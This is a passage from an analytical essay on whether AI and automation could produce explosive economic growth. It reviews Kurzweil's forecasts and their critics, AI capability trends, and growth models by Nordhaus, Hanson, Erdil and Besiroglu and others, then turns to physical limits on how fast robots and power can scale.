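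FAI treats the 3.5 percent figure as a minimum that Kurzweil predicted. One could defend him because he wrote that the economy was capable of growing faster than the Federal Reserve allowed, which isn't quite a forecast. His statement that growth would double every decade is clearly a forecast, though, and it is much further from what happened.

The economist Arnold Kling wrote on Econlib (2005) that worries about the national debt and the cost of pensions would become trivial if output per person in 2025 was more than five times its 2005 level. That would have taken growth of 8.4 percent a year. FAI puts output per person at about $44,000 in 2005 and $70,000 now, a rise of about 60 percent. This probably overstates the rise, because the $44,000 appears to be in 2005 prices. After adjusting for inflation, the rise was closer to 30 percent.

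In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), which FAI quotes at length, Kurzweil acknowledged that measured productivity growth had slowed since the 1990s and called this one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade. His main explanation is that national accounts miss the value of information products. In 1963 his university paid $3.1 million for a computer, and the full amount counted as economic activity. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful but counts for a few hundred dollars.

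He also tried to estimate what free services are worth by valuing the time people spend on them at the minimum wage or more. On this basis, social media gives Americans more than $1 trillion of benefit a year, while only about $36 billion of advertising revenue appears in the accounts.

A trillion dollars was about 5 percent of US output in 2020. Social media took about 15 years to become that popular, so counting the full trillion would have added perhaps a third of a percentage point to annual growth. Kurzweil's doubling rule would require more than ten extra points. The method also counts every minute online as pure gain, although people gave up television and other pastimes to be there. In 2001 Kurzweil similarly argued that official statistics understated improvements in quality by about one percentage point a year. That is also too small to make up the difference, and if statisticians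 were already missing as much before 2000, the understatement cannot explain a slowdown afterwards.

FAI suggests the simpler explanation that extra computing power is worth less the more of it people already have. A phone that is ten times faster is rarely worth ten times as much to its owner. Cheap computing might even reduce output. FAI cites a 2021 paper by Aguiar and colleagues suggesting that better video games led young men to work less.

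### Whether the curves can continue

Critics have also questioned whether the growth is exponential. The physicist Theodore Modis argues that nothing in nature follows a pure exponential, and that real growth follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens at a ceiling. It is nearly impossible to estimate the ceiling from early data, because when a logistic has reached 1 percent of its final height, an exponential fitted to its earliest stretch is still only 1 percent too high. Kurzweil writes of a "knee" at which exponential growth seems to explode. Modis argues that if the process is logistic, the quantity will grow only another hundredfold or so after the knee.

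Kurzweil agrees that each technology follows an S-curve, and in 2001 he predicted that transistors would stop shrinking by 2019. He claims that a new technology takes over whenever progress in an old one levels off, as happened four times between the electromechanical calculator and the integrated circuit. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next and thought the physical limits of computation were more than a century away. The four past transitions are evidence that engineers tend to find a replacement, but they don't prove that the next one will arrive on time.

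Kurzweil's broader claim, that technical progress of every kind is accelerating, has weaker support. It relies on lists of milestones, from the first cells through the wheel to the World Wide Web, with ever shorter gaps between them. But people remember recent events in more detail, so the gaps would tend to shrink towards the present even if the pace of change were constant. The Web gets its own entry, for example, while thousands of years of improvements to farming may be combined into one. Modis compiled some of the lists that Kurzweil used in 2005, but concluded from them that the pace of change is probably near its peak.

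Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that software was the bigger obstacle. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* outlines their reasoning. Human-level AI needs the right software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect any of these to succeed by 2045, mainly because of what they called the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they observe that understanding a natural system more deeply usually takes more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. Understanding the brain should therefore become harder as neuroscience advances.

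In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. Even the essay had said that hardware was necessary but not sufficient. In it, Kurzweil favoured developing the software by scanning living brains from the inside, by about 2030, with robots the size of blood cells. The essay also mentioned, more briefly, that people might train large neural networks to read.

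The second idea is close to how developers built today's language models. They did not need a detailed theory of the brain, so the complexity brake did not stop them, although it may still hold for neuroscience. Allen and Greaves seem to have underestimated the from-scratch approach, and Kurzweil was more hopeful about a different one.

### Whether more computing means more capability

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) accepts that hardware has improved exponentially but denies that intelligence has kept up. He relies on a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in each of which exponential increases in computing power produced roughly linear gains in performance. He adds that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion,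 computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which few people would accept.

Thorstad's evidence shows that progress has required a lot of resources, but whether it has been linear depends on the scale. In chess, for example, a 400-point rating lead means the stronger player's expected score is ten times the weaker player's, and an 800-point lead means it is a hundred times. A program that gains the same number of points every year therefore improves linearly in points but exponentially in odds. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and says nobody has yet produced a plausible one.

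A newer candidate for measuring AI capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50 percent chance of completing. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures task length by how long the task takes skilled people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a doubling about every five months. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in 28 months.

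This extrapolation could fail just as Kurzweil's could, if the trend turns out to be an S-curve and levels off. METR also warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so the latest part of the curve is the least certain. A 50% success rate is also too low for most jobs, unless checking the result is much cheaper than doing the work.

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many AI tests into a single Capabilities Index. Its *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports best scores of 150 for GPT-5 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Since 2024 the best score has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year, so AI progress has been roughly linear on this index, while it has been roughly exponential on METR's measure over much the same period. Index points, like chess rating points, have no natural meaning outside their own scale, so a linear rise is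 not evidence of slow progress.

The measure closest to Nordhaus's series is the price of a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) found that the price of matching a given test score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score. Even a ninefold yearly drop is much faster than the long-run fall in the cost of computing. But these are prices per unit of text, and newer models often write much more text to solve a problem, so the cost of finishing a task may fall more slowly.

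Cheaper AI capability also affects how Thorstad's argument applies to economics. In an online exchange about *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and a co-author's reply to sceptics, a critic noted that AI models need exponentially more computing power for linear gains in accuracy. The co-author answered that people could also use the extra power to run more copies of a model, each working on a different task. The critic doubted that identical copies would be as useful as different people, since they would share blind spots. That is a serious problem for research, but probably a smaller one for routine work, where a firm may be happy with a thousand copies of one competent worker.

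### From capability to output

These curves are not forecasts of economic growth. Nordhaus writes that rapid progress in computing "has no necessary implication for aggregate economic growth", because the economy depends on more than information. Consumers also need food and other physical goods, and most goods still take labour, energy and natural resources to produce.

To get from a capability curve to a growth rate, we need to know how much of the economy uses the capability and what else production requires. In the simplest case,

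$$\text{growth added} \approx s \times g$$

where $g$ is the rate at which computing improves relative to other inputs, and $s$ is computing's share of all production costs. The share is small if few firms use the technology, however capable it is. It also changes over time, depending on the elasticity of substitution between computing and everything else.

If computing starts at 4 percent of costs and improves by 53 percent a year while other inputs do not improve, it initially adds about 1.7 percent a year to growth. Its later contribution depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs. If the elasticity is exactly one, computing's share of costs and its contribution to growth stay constant. If it is 1.5, firms keep shifting towards computing, which makes up three quarters of costs after 20 years, and growth reaches 37 percent a year. If it is 0.5, computing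 becomes so cheap that its share of costs practically disappears, along with its contribution to growth.

Kurzweil in effect assumed something like the second case in his forecast. AI could make that case more likely than earlier computers did, because a system that can do more kinds of work can replace more kinds of input. But METR's horizon and Epoch's index do not measure what share of the economy's work their tests represent, or what labor and materials the remaining work would need.

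## Models in which machines replace labour

The workshop stopped growing because it had only ten workers to run its machines. If machines could do everything those workers do, including building more machines, the owner would never run short of workers, and investment could keep output growing without new inventions. But growth would be explosive only if the machines were cheap relative to what they produce.

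### Output in proportion to machines

When machines do all the work, the capital share is one, and the workshop formula shrinks to

$$Y = AK$$

where $A$ is now output per unit of capital. Trammell and Korinek describe it as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. As before, people invest a share $s$ of output, and a share $\delta$ of the machines wears out. Dividing the yearly change in capital by the capital stock gives the growth rate:

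$$g = sA - \delta$$

Growth equals the saving rate times output per unit of capital, minus the depreciation rate. It doesn't slow, because doubling the number of machines always doubles output. The table shows growth with 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation.

| Yearly output per dollar of machines | Growth per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| $0.33 | 3 percent | 21 years |
| $1.40 | 30 percent | 2.6 years |
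| $2.00 | 45 percent | 1.9 years |

An economy run entirely by machines might grow no faster than today's. If each dollar of machines produced 33 cents of output, growth would reach at most 28 percent, short of Davidson's 30 percent, even if people invested everything they produced.

The actual ratio is close to the lowest in the table. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, put US output in 2019 at about $20 trillion and the capital stock at about $70 trillion, or 29 cents of output per dollar of capital. That output also took the work of about 180 million people. If a machine that could replace one worker cost $1 million, replacing them all would take another $180 trillion of capital, and each dollar of capital would then produce only 8 cents a year. Reinvesting a quarter of that would add 2 cents, less than the 5 cents lost to wear, so the stock of machines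 would shrink.

Firms would replace workers with machines only once the machines cost less. Trammell and Korinek point out that this could happen even if robots never got cheaper, because ordinary technical progress raises wages until a worker costs more than a robot. They conclude that a period of rapid growth is likely eventually, as long as people can build machines that do all work at some price. The argument doesn't establish when this would happen, and it could take a very long time.

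Land and other natural resources complicate the picture because investment can't increase them. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5 percent. If that share stayed at 5 percent, output would rise with the 0.95 power of capital, and growth from capital alone would eventually fade. But the capital stock would have to grow about a millionfold before output per machine fell by half. If machines are poor substitutes for natural resources, the resource share rises as machines multiply, and growth stops sooner. (Shortages of energy and construction capacity might slow it well before then.)

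Growth speeds up if the machines keep improving, because this raises $A$. In Trammell and Korinek's illustration, the number of robots doubles in the first year and triples in the second.

### Nordhaus's model of partial replacement

Machines don't have to replace workers perfectly for this to happen. Nordhaus divides all inputs into information capital, which improves quickly, and everything else, which he treats as labour. He leaves out depreciation, so information capital grows at the rate $sY/K$. Output then grows at a weighted average of the growth in the two inputs:

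$$g_Y = \theta\left(h + \frac{sY}{K}\right) + (1-\theta)\,n$$

Here $\theta$ is information capital's share of income, $h$ is the rate at which that capital improves, and $n$ is the growth of the labour force.

With an elasticity of substitution above one, information capital's share of income rises towards one as it gets cheaper. The labour term disappears, and output becomes proportional to capital, as in the all-machine economy. But this capital improves at rate $h$, so output per unit of capital grows at rate $h$ too:

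$$g_Y \approx h + s\left(\frac{Y}{K}\right)_{0} e^{ht}$$

The growth rate therefore has a constant part and a part that keeps rising. If information capital improves by 10 percent a year, the rising part doubles about every seven years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, remarks that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Output still stays finite at every date.

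Nordhaus found the result so surprising that he ran a simulation to check it. With a constant labour force, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth exceeded 200 percent a year after about 70 years.

The wait is long because the elasticity is modest. At an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of information capital's income to all other income grows only a fifth as fast as the effective amount of information capital per worker. If that amount grows by 15 percent a year, the ratio takes about 23 years to double. An economy could be on this path for decades while information capital earned only a small share of income and growth looked normal.

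Wages also accelerate in the simulation, growing at 200 percent a year by year 80. With a constant labour force, wages in this kind of model rise in proportion to output raised to the power of one divided by the elasticity, which is 0.8 here. If output rises a thousandfold, wages rise about 250-fold, while labour's share of income falls to a quarter of what it was. This wage growth depends on machines being imperfect substitutes for labour, so that people still add something machines can't fully supply.

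If the elasticity of substitution is exactly one, growth settles at a steady rate. For example, if information capital earned 10 percent of income and improved by 10 percent a year, it would add 1.1 percent a year to output per worker indefinitely. If the elasticity is below one, output eventually grows only as fast as the labour force. Nordhaus concluded from US data that the singularity was not near.

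### Hanson's market for investment

These calculations take the saving rate as given. In the 1998 paper that suggested a move to faster growth in roughly a century and a half, Hanson asked where the investment would come from. He treated investment as a market in which technology creates projects that need capital and savers supply it if the return is high enough.

Investors undertake the most profitable projects first and stop when the next one would pay less than savers require. The last project they undertake is the marginal project, and its return sets the market rate.

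Hanson thinks competition prevents a brilliant invention from raising growth if it improves only the most attractive projects. Few people hold a long-term right to attempt a particular project, so firms race to be first. They start as soon as they expect to earn the market rate, even if everyone would earn more by waiting, and the race uses up the extra return. For example, Microsoft's dominance in PC operating systems gave it many attractive investments, but it first had to win a contest in which rivals tried harder because the prize was so large. If investors see an invention coming, it may make a moderate number of projects far more productive and still leave growth unchanged. To raise growth a lot, it has to improve the marginal project, which means improving almost every kind of capital.

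On the other side of the market, savers prefer to consume now. Hanson puts their discount rate, $p$, at about 3 percent a year. He gets this from evolution. A child shares half a parent's genes, so a parent should value resources for a child one generation from now at half as much as resources today. Savers also want a higher return if they expect to be richer later, because an extra dollar will then matter less to them. In his main case the return they require is

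$$r = p + g$$

where $g$ is the growth of consumption per person.

Investors keep only a fraction $i$ of what a project yields, since other people can often copy it or benefit from it in other ways. If the full yield is $R$, then $r = iR$. Total consumption grows at $g + n = sR$, where $n$ is population growth and $s$ is the fraction of all capital, including people's skills, that goes into making more capital. Writing $x$ for $s/i$ and solving for growth gives

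$$g = \frac{xp - n}{1 - x}$$

(The formula Hanson prints for growth per person actually gives total growth, including population.) With his 1995 figure of 1.4 percent for population growth, the results are:

| Saving relative to the share investors keep ($x$) | Growth per person | Return to savers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.2 percent | 3.2 percent |
| 68 percent (1995) | 2 percent | 5 percent |
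| 90 percent | 13 percent | 16 percent |
| 95 percent | 29 percent | 32 percent |
| 99 percent | 157 percent | 160 percent |

The model has two growth modes. In the slow mode, better technology mostly leads people to save more, and returns hardly change. As $x$ approaches 100 percent, saving can't rise much further, so better technology raises returns and speeds up growth instead.

An economic singularity in this model requires the return on the marginal project to become very large and the savings rate to approach $i$. It also requires investors to keep less than the full benefit of their projects, so that investment benefits other people on balance. Otherwise, $i$ would be at least one, and people would have to save all their income.

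Hanson estimated that $x$ was 13 percent in 1750, 34 percent in 1825, 50 percent in 1905 and 68 percent in 1995. A straight line through these figures reaches 100 percent near 2150, and he called a singularity around then possible "though not obvious". The line is flimsy evidence because he inferred $x$ from growth rates by assuming the model was correct, rather than measuring it, and the 1750 figure relies on two countries.

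World output grew by about 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, and population by about 1.2 percent. The same method gives an $x$ of 67 percent for those years, so $x$ has not risen further, but the data are too rough to show that the trend has ended.

He also doubted that any single technology could bring the date forward by much. When computers get cheaper, the cost of training people who understand both computers and the business that uses them doesn't fall as much. Even free electricity generation would have had only a minor effect at first, because by his account most of the price of electricity covered delivery to customers.

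### What a machine worker costs

A machine that could do any job might be broad enough to meet Hanson's condition, and a few months later he modelled one. He announced the first version of the model in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998). The later version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, compares workers to horses. Carriages made horses more useful, and cars then replaced them.

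In his simplest model, labour earns 25 percent of output, ordinary computers 2 percent and other capital 50 percent. The shares add up to less than one because he assumes diminishing returns to all inputs together, which keeps growth steady and the estimates conservative. The price of computers halves every two years, a fall of about 35 percent a year in continuous terms. General technology improves by 1 percent a year, and population grows by 1.5 percent. While machine workers are too expensive to use, output grows at

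$$\frac{1 + 0.25\times 1.5 + 0.02\times 34.7}{1 - 0.5 - 0.02} \approx 4.3 \text{ percent}$$

Once machines can do any job more cheaply than people, computers take over labour's 25 percent as well:

$$\frac{1 + 0.27\times 34.7}{1 - 0.5 - 0.27} \approx 45 \text{ percent}$$

The economy then doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Nearly all of the increase in growth comes from the falling price of computers. If the price stopped falling after machines had replaced every worker, the formula would again give 4.3 percent growth, so in this model replacing labour would raise long-run growth only if machines kept getting cheaper.

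Wages first rise with output per person. Once machines replace workers, no employer would pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job, so wages halve every two years, possibly falling below what people need to live on. People could still get richer if they kept their share of the capital. They might also prefer to have other people do some jobs. If those jobs earned 5 percent of output, growth would be about 31 percent, and wages would rise with output again.

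Hanson also tried a version in which technology improves with experience, and it produced much faster growth. When machines take over slightly less than one of labour's 25 percentage points of output, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months. When they take over one full point, growth accelerates without limit. A model this sensitive to its inputs isn't much use for forecasting, and Hanson used the less sensitive version for his main results.

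He also argued against dismissing such fast growth out of hand, citing his projection from past growth. It gave a median date of around 2025 for the economy to start doubling every year or two, but this hasn't happened.

Erdil and Besiroglu start from the cost of a single AI worker instead. In their calculation, technology stands still and people divide investment between AI workers and other capital. They set labour's share of output at 70 percent and choose the division that gives the fastest growth. Before depreciation, the growth rate is

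$$g \approx \frac{1262\,s}{c^{\,0.7}}$$

where $c$ is the cost in dollars of an AI system that does the work of one average employee. They estimate this at $15,000, using the price of Nvidia's H100 chip and a guess that the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. A dollar of capital would then produce about $1.50 a year, and a saving rate of 20 percent would give 30 percent growth.

The answer changes a lot with the cost of the worker. These figures all assume 20 percent saving:

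| Assumption | Cost per worker | Growth before depreciation |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate | $15,000 | 30 percent |
| Every worker also needs a $100,000 robot | $115,000 | 7 percent |
| The brain needs ten times more computing | $150,000 | 6 percent |
| Computing is ten times cheaper | $1,500 | 151 percent |

Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the higher brain estimate makes explosive growth look unlikely at the prices they used. But they expected the price of computing to halve every two and a half years, which would cut it to a tenth in about eight years. They left out robots because future robot prices are hard to predict, though they put an industrial robot that does jobs like spot welding at roughly $100,000. Many jobs don't need a robot body, so the average cost of replacing a worker would be somewhere between the cost with such a robot and the cost without one.

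Depreciation is a bigger problem. They treat it as negligible, yet their estimate of computing costs assumes that a chip lasts three years. If all capital wore out at 30 percent a year, the economy would hardly grow with a 20 percent saving rate. As they point out, a rate of 40 percent would bring growth back to about 30 percent, and some East Asian countries have saved that much.

The $15,000 also appears to be the cost of one year's work, while the formula requires the full price of a machine worker that lasts for years. They allow $30,000 for the chip and $30,000 for three years of energy, and the chip could run about 1.6 brains at 40 percent utilisation. The price per worker is then roughly $37,500, which would cut growth to 16 percent before depreciation. However, their energy allowance looks generous, and if computing has kept getting cheaper at the rate they expected, the price would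 by now have fallen back to about $16,000.

A delay between saving and the arrival of new machines also reduces growth. According to the equations in Erdil and Besiroglu's appendix, an average delay of one year would lower growth from 30 percent to 24 percent, and a delay of three years would lower it to 19 percent. They do not strongly endorse the calculation because it simplifies so much, but it shows that explosive growth from capital alone is possible at attainable prices if software can match the brain's efficiency.

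### Data as a product of the economy

In the models above, apart from Hanson's variation on experience, machines either stay the same or improve for reasons outside the model. In *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), the economy itself generates the improvement. Doing a task produces data, such as call transcripts, legal files or videos of surgery, that developers can use to train AI systems for that task. In the model, these data never depreciate, and machine productivity in each task rises with the amount of data raised to a power $\eta$ between zero and one, so returns diminish. If $\eta$ is one half, four times the data doubles productivity.

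Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks can be poor substitutes for one another. If the stock of capital is fixed, automation is slow in the long run. Machines may take over many tasks quickly at first, but people remain cheaper for a long tail of other tasks.

Adding investment changes the outcome completely. In a simplified version with machines doing every task, no depreciation and suitable units, output is $D^{\eta}K$, where $D$ is the stock of data. Each unit of output adds one unit of data and $s$ units of capital, so after a while capital is about $s$ times the stock of data. Data then grow according to

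$$\frac{dD}{dt} = Y \approx s\,D^{1+\eta}$$

The model's equation is the hyperbolic one that researchers fitted to world population and output, with $B$ equal to $\eta$, so its solution becomes infinite at a finite date. Steeply diminishing returns delay this but can't prevent it, because data and capital each make the other more productive.

Farboodi and colleagues prove a more general result in a model that includes depreciation and lets households choose how much to save. Unlike Nordhaus's, their result doesn't require an elasticity of substitution above one. Labour and capital can be poor substitutes in the economy as a whole at any given moment, but as data accumulate, more tasks become cheaper to do by machine. Wages eventually stagnate because people compete with a perfect substitute in every task.

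The proof shows that the economy reaches infinity in finite time, but that time could be long. In the simplified version, an economy now growing at 3 percent a year would reach infinity in 100 years if $\eta$ were one half, and in more than 360 years if $\eta$ were one tenth.

The date can't be taken literally either. Farboodi and colleagues assume that productivity rises without limit as AI systems make fewer errors, and they call this assumption substantial. If some errors always remain, or if performing a task perfectly has only finite value, output per unit of capital reaches a ceiling. Growth then settles at the rate for the all-machine economy, $sA-\delta$, which might be 3 percent or 45 percent. They also assume a fixed set of tasks. People can learn a new task from much less data than a machine needs, so if new tasks kept appearing quickly, there would be work that people could do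 better for a while.

### Saving, demand and substitution

A saving rate of 25 percent could prove too low. When each dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year and capital earns a third of output, its return after 5 percent depreciation is about 6 percent a year. If machines did all the work, capital would earn all of the output and return 28 percent. With savers like those in Hanson's 1998 model, growth would then be 25 percent a year instead of 3 percent, but only because they would save 91 percent of output, which is hard to imagine.

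Trammell and Korinek note that higher returns could push saving either way. People who live mainly on income from capital save more than people who live on wages, so a shift of income from workers to owners might raise the saving rate. But if retired people own most of the capital, they might spend the income instead. If machines also keep improving, saving would fall far enough to stop growth from accelerating only if people's interest in further consumption faded quickly as they got richer.

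Another question is who would buy all the output, since AI workers don't consume anything and the number of people would hardly change. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology. Given how most people live, that seems like enough demand to absorb the growth for a while. But at 45 percent a year, output would grow a thousandfold in less than 19 years, and it is much less clear what people would want by then.

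Consumers might, for instance, value some services only when a person provides them. Suppose this is true of a quarter of today's tasks, and consumers are reluctant to replace those tasks with other things (an elasticity of substitution of one third). By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, unlimited output from the other three quarters would still raise total output eightfold. Growth would average 30 percent a year if the change took eight years, or 11 percent if it took twenty, and the boost would then end. Erdil and Besiroglu think these assumptions are too pessimistic. With the values they prefer, output rises at least a thousandfold.

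Nordhaus also modelled substitution by consumers instead of producers. In his example, people buy information and handicrafts, and only information gets cheaper to produce, by 10 percent a year. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, the ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts rises by 2.5 percent a year. Starting from a 2 percent share, information would take more than 150 years to reach half of all spending. Even then, productivity in this version could never add more than 10 percent a year to growth, because information doesn't help to produce more information, as fast growth on the supply side requires.

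Erdil and Besiroglu cite a review of US estimates that puts the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in production at 0.45 to 0.87. In Nordhaus's model, progress in information technology would eventually stop affecting growth at any value in that range. But the estimates come from machines that could do only part of the work, and a machine able to do any job would be a different kind of input. In the model of Farboodi and colleagues, an economist could measure an elasticity below one for decades before growth exploded. The low estimates are therefore good evidence that the explosion hasn't started, but only weak evidence that it never will. Supporters of the singularity idea have no direct evidence on this point either, because nobody can estimate the elasticity for machines that don't exist yet.

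Machines might also replace workers in some industries long before they do in others. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy where machines can build machines without human help, but people still help to make consumer goods. The stock of machines could grow by 45 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers in making consumer goods were exactly one, and capital received a third of the income from those goods, consumption would grow by 15 percent a year and workers would keep the other two thirds of that income. With a lower elasticity, consumption would eventually stop growing however many machines there were, unless people found ways to make workers more productive.

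## Limits on how fast machines can be built and put to use

An economy run by machines would still have to build factories, mine metal and generate electricity, all of which take time. The amount of land on Earth and the sunlight reaching it would also limit the economy's total size.

A limit on the economy's size determines how long fast growth can last, while a limit on how fast the stock of machines can grow can rule out explosive growth altogether. An economy with room to grow a hundredfold could grow at 30 percent a year for about 17.5 years. But if the stock of machines takes at least five years to double, it can't grow faster than 15 percent a year, however much land and sunlight remain.

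### How long machines take to copy themselves

Suppose a dollar's worth of machines produces another dollar's worth every year, and the owners reinvest everything. "Machines" here has to include whatever the machines depend on, such as chips, mines, buildings and power stations. If new machines started building more machines at once, the stock would double in about eight months.

In practice, there is a delay between paying for a machine and putting it to work. If the delay is $L$ years, the machines that start work today come from the output of $L$ years ago, when the stock was smaller by a factor of $e^{-gL}$. Ignoring wear, the stock therefore grows at a rate $g$ that satisfies

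$$g = A\,e^{-gL}$$

where $A$ is again yearly output per dollar of machines. With $A$ equal to one, the results are:

| Delay before new machines work | Time to double | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 years | 172 percent |
| 1 year | 1.2 years | 76 percent |
| 2 years | 1.6 years | 53 percent |
| 4 years | 2.3 years | 35 percent |

Even a four-year delay leaves growth above Davidson's threshold if the machines are this productive. But delays also reduce the benefit of better machines. With a two-year delay, making the machines ten times as productive cuts the doubling time only from 20 months to about 8.

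*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates the fastest rate at which US industries could expand together if robots and chips replaced the workers. The calculation applies a method devised by John von Neumann to government tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what equipment and buildings each one holds. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips hardly changes the result, because they make up such a small part of output.

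Davidson and Rose Hadshar reached a similar figure in their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*. They estimated that robot factories using present-day physical technology could reproduce themselves about once a year if AI did all the thinking, and that much smaller machines might eventually do so in days or weeks.

These estimates seem high, given that the US economy produces only 29 cents of output a year per dollar of capital. An economy that doubles every year must produce at least 69 cents. The difference probably comes from the kind of capital. Much of today's capital consists of homes, offices and shops, while Binder's fastest-growing economy makes almost nothing except machinery, materials, energy and factories. If that economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every 20 months, and the supply of goods for people would double at the same rate.

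Binder measures physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because prices would change too much for the conversion to be meaningful. The result is therefore not directly comparable with Davidson's threshold for gross world product. The calculation also assumes that AI can operate machinery as well as people do, and the tables provide no way to test this.

Binder optimistically calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. This assumes the robot does paid work day and night. If it replaced one 40-hour-a-week job, payback would take about six months, and longer after counting electricity, repairs and computing.

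### Building speeds in 2026

The machine economy would start from a small base. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated current robot production and how fast it has been growing.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
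| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots (mostly vacuum cleaners) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The humanoid figure is the least informative, because there are very few humanoids and most buyers want them for research or marketing. Robotic arms already do useful work in factories, and their production is growing by only about 9 percent a year.

Robot production could grow faster if robots suddenly became much more useful. Denain and Rivière looked at how other industries responded to sudden demand, mostly in wartime. US fighter plane production was growing by 25 percent a year before the Second World War and by 180 percent a year during it. They concluded that a demand shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. The range excludes their fastest case, American synthetic rubber, which went from almost no growth to more than quadrupling every year, and their slowest, the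 small drones used in Ukraine, where the factor rose by about a fifth.

The first delay is the time it takes to build new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is feasible in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, though converting an existing car plant can take as little as six months.

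The next tightest constraint is the supply of reducers, the precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers make about three million a year of one type that humanoids need. Each robot uses six, so production can't exceed about 500,000 humanoids a year until suppliers expand.

If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Making ten million a year would take as much floor space as about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, yet that output would be small compared with the US workforce of about 180 million. If production then doubled every year, the total built would pass 180 million in the fifth year. Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion and leave out robots building robots, so their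 estimates apply to the period before Binder's feedback begins.

Electricity would be slower to expand. In Binder's simulation of the transition, electricity generation first doubles in about four years, which requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubles again in another two, which requires 41 percent a year. An engineer's online post, *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, puts the growth of China's electricity production at 14.2 percent a year between 2004 and 2007, and the peak growth of South Korea's capital stock at 13.2 percent. Even Binder's first doubling would therefore have to exceed the pace of one of the fastest expansions on record.

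The engineer doesn't see the old records as a limit. Much of the cost of complicated equipment, such as an MRI scanner, comes from skilled work spread over few units, so free skilled labour could make it far cheaper. Solar panels return the energy used to make them in about a year, which would allow growth much faster than 30 percent. These are fair points about cost, but a transmission line also needs a route and permission to build, and cheap engineers may not speed those up much.

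Erdil and Besiroglu also cite China, where growth stayed at about 10 percent for long periods and peaked at 15 percent. They note that explosive growth only requires doubling that peak. However, China was catching up and could buy machines and copy methods that already existed abroad, which the world as a whole cannot do.

### The cost of hurrying

If everyone wants chips at once, the price of chips rises. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's model of AI and the world economy, which includes this effect. In the model, people invest in computing, more computing allows AI to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

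Faster expansion costs more per unit. If $x$ is the amount of new computing hardware installed in a year as a share of the existing stock, the default settings give

$$\frac{\text{cost}}{\text{ordinary price}} = \frac{(1+2x)^4 - 1}{8x}$$

Adding a tenth of the existing stock of hardware in a year costs 1.3 times the ordinary price. The multiple rises to 3.75 for adding half the stock and to ten for adding as much as already exists. Hardware wears out at 30 percent a year, a rate based on how long graphics chips lasted in one supercomputer, so replacing the worn-out hardware alone costs 2.3 times the ordinary price.

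The two-year timescale in the formula comes from a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020, which took an average of 1.6 to 2.2 years to complete, depending on the region. The fourth power is Epoch's judgement that these extra costs rise more steeply for chips than for ordinary capital, where they are usually assumed to rise with the square of investment, because the chip supply chain is harder to expand.

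*GATE* is more useful for studying how such costs slow an expansion than for judging whether one will happen, because it assumes that enough computing will eventually automate every task. Growth in the model is probably too fast because a single planner makes all the investment decisions and, by default, knows how automation will proceed. The model also has no separate limit on electricity supply. But it leaves out any effect of AI on scientific research outside computing, and this omission could make growth too slow.

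### Sunlight and waste heat

The Earth receives about 5 × 10²⁴ joules of energy from the sun each year, by the figures in *GATE*, and people use about 5 × 10²⁰. Energy use could therefore grow 10,000-fold before it matched the sunlight. At a growth rate $r$, this takes

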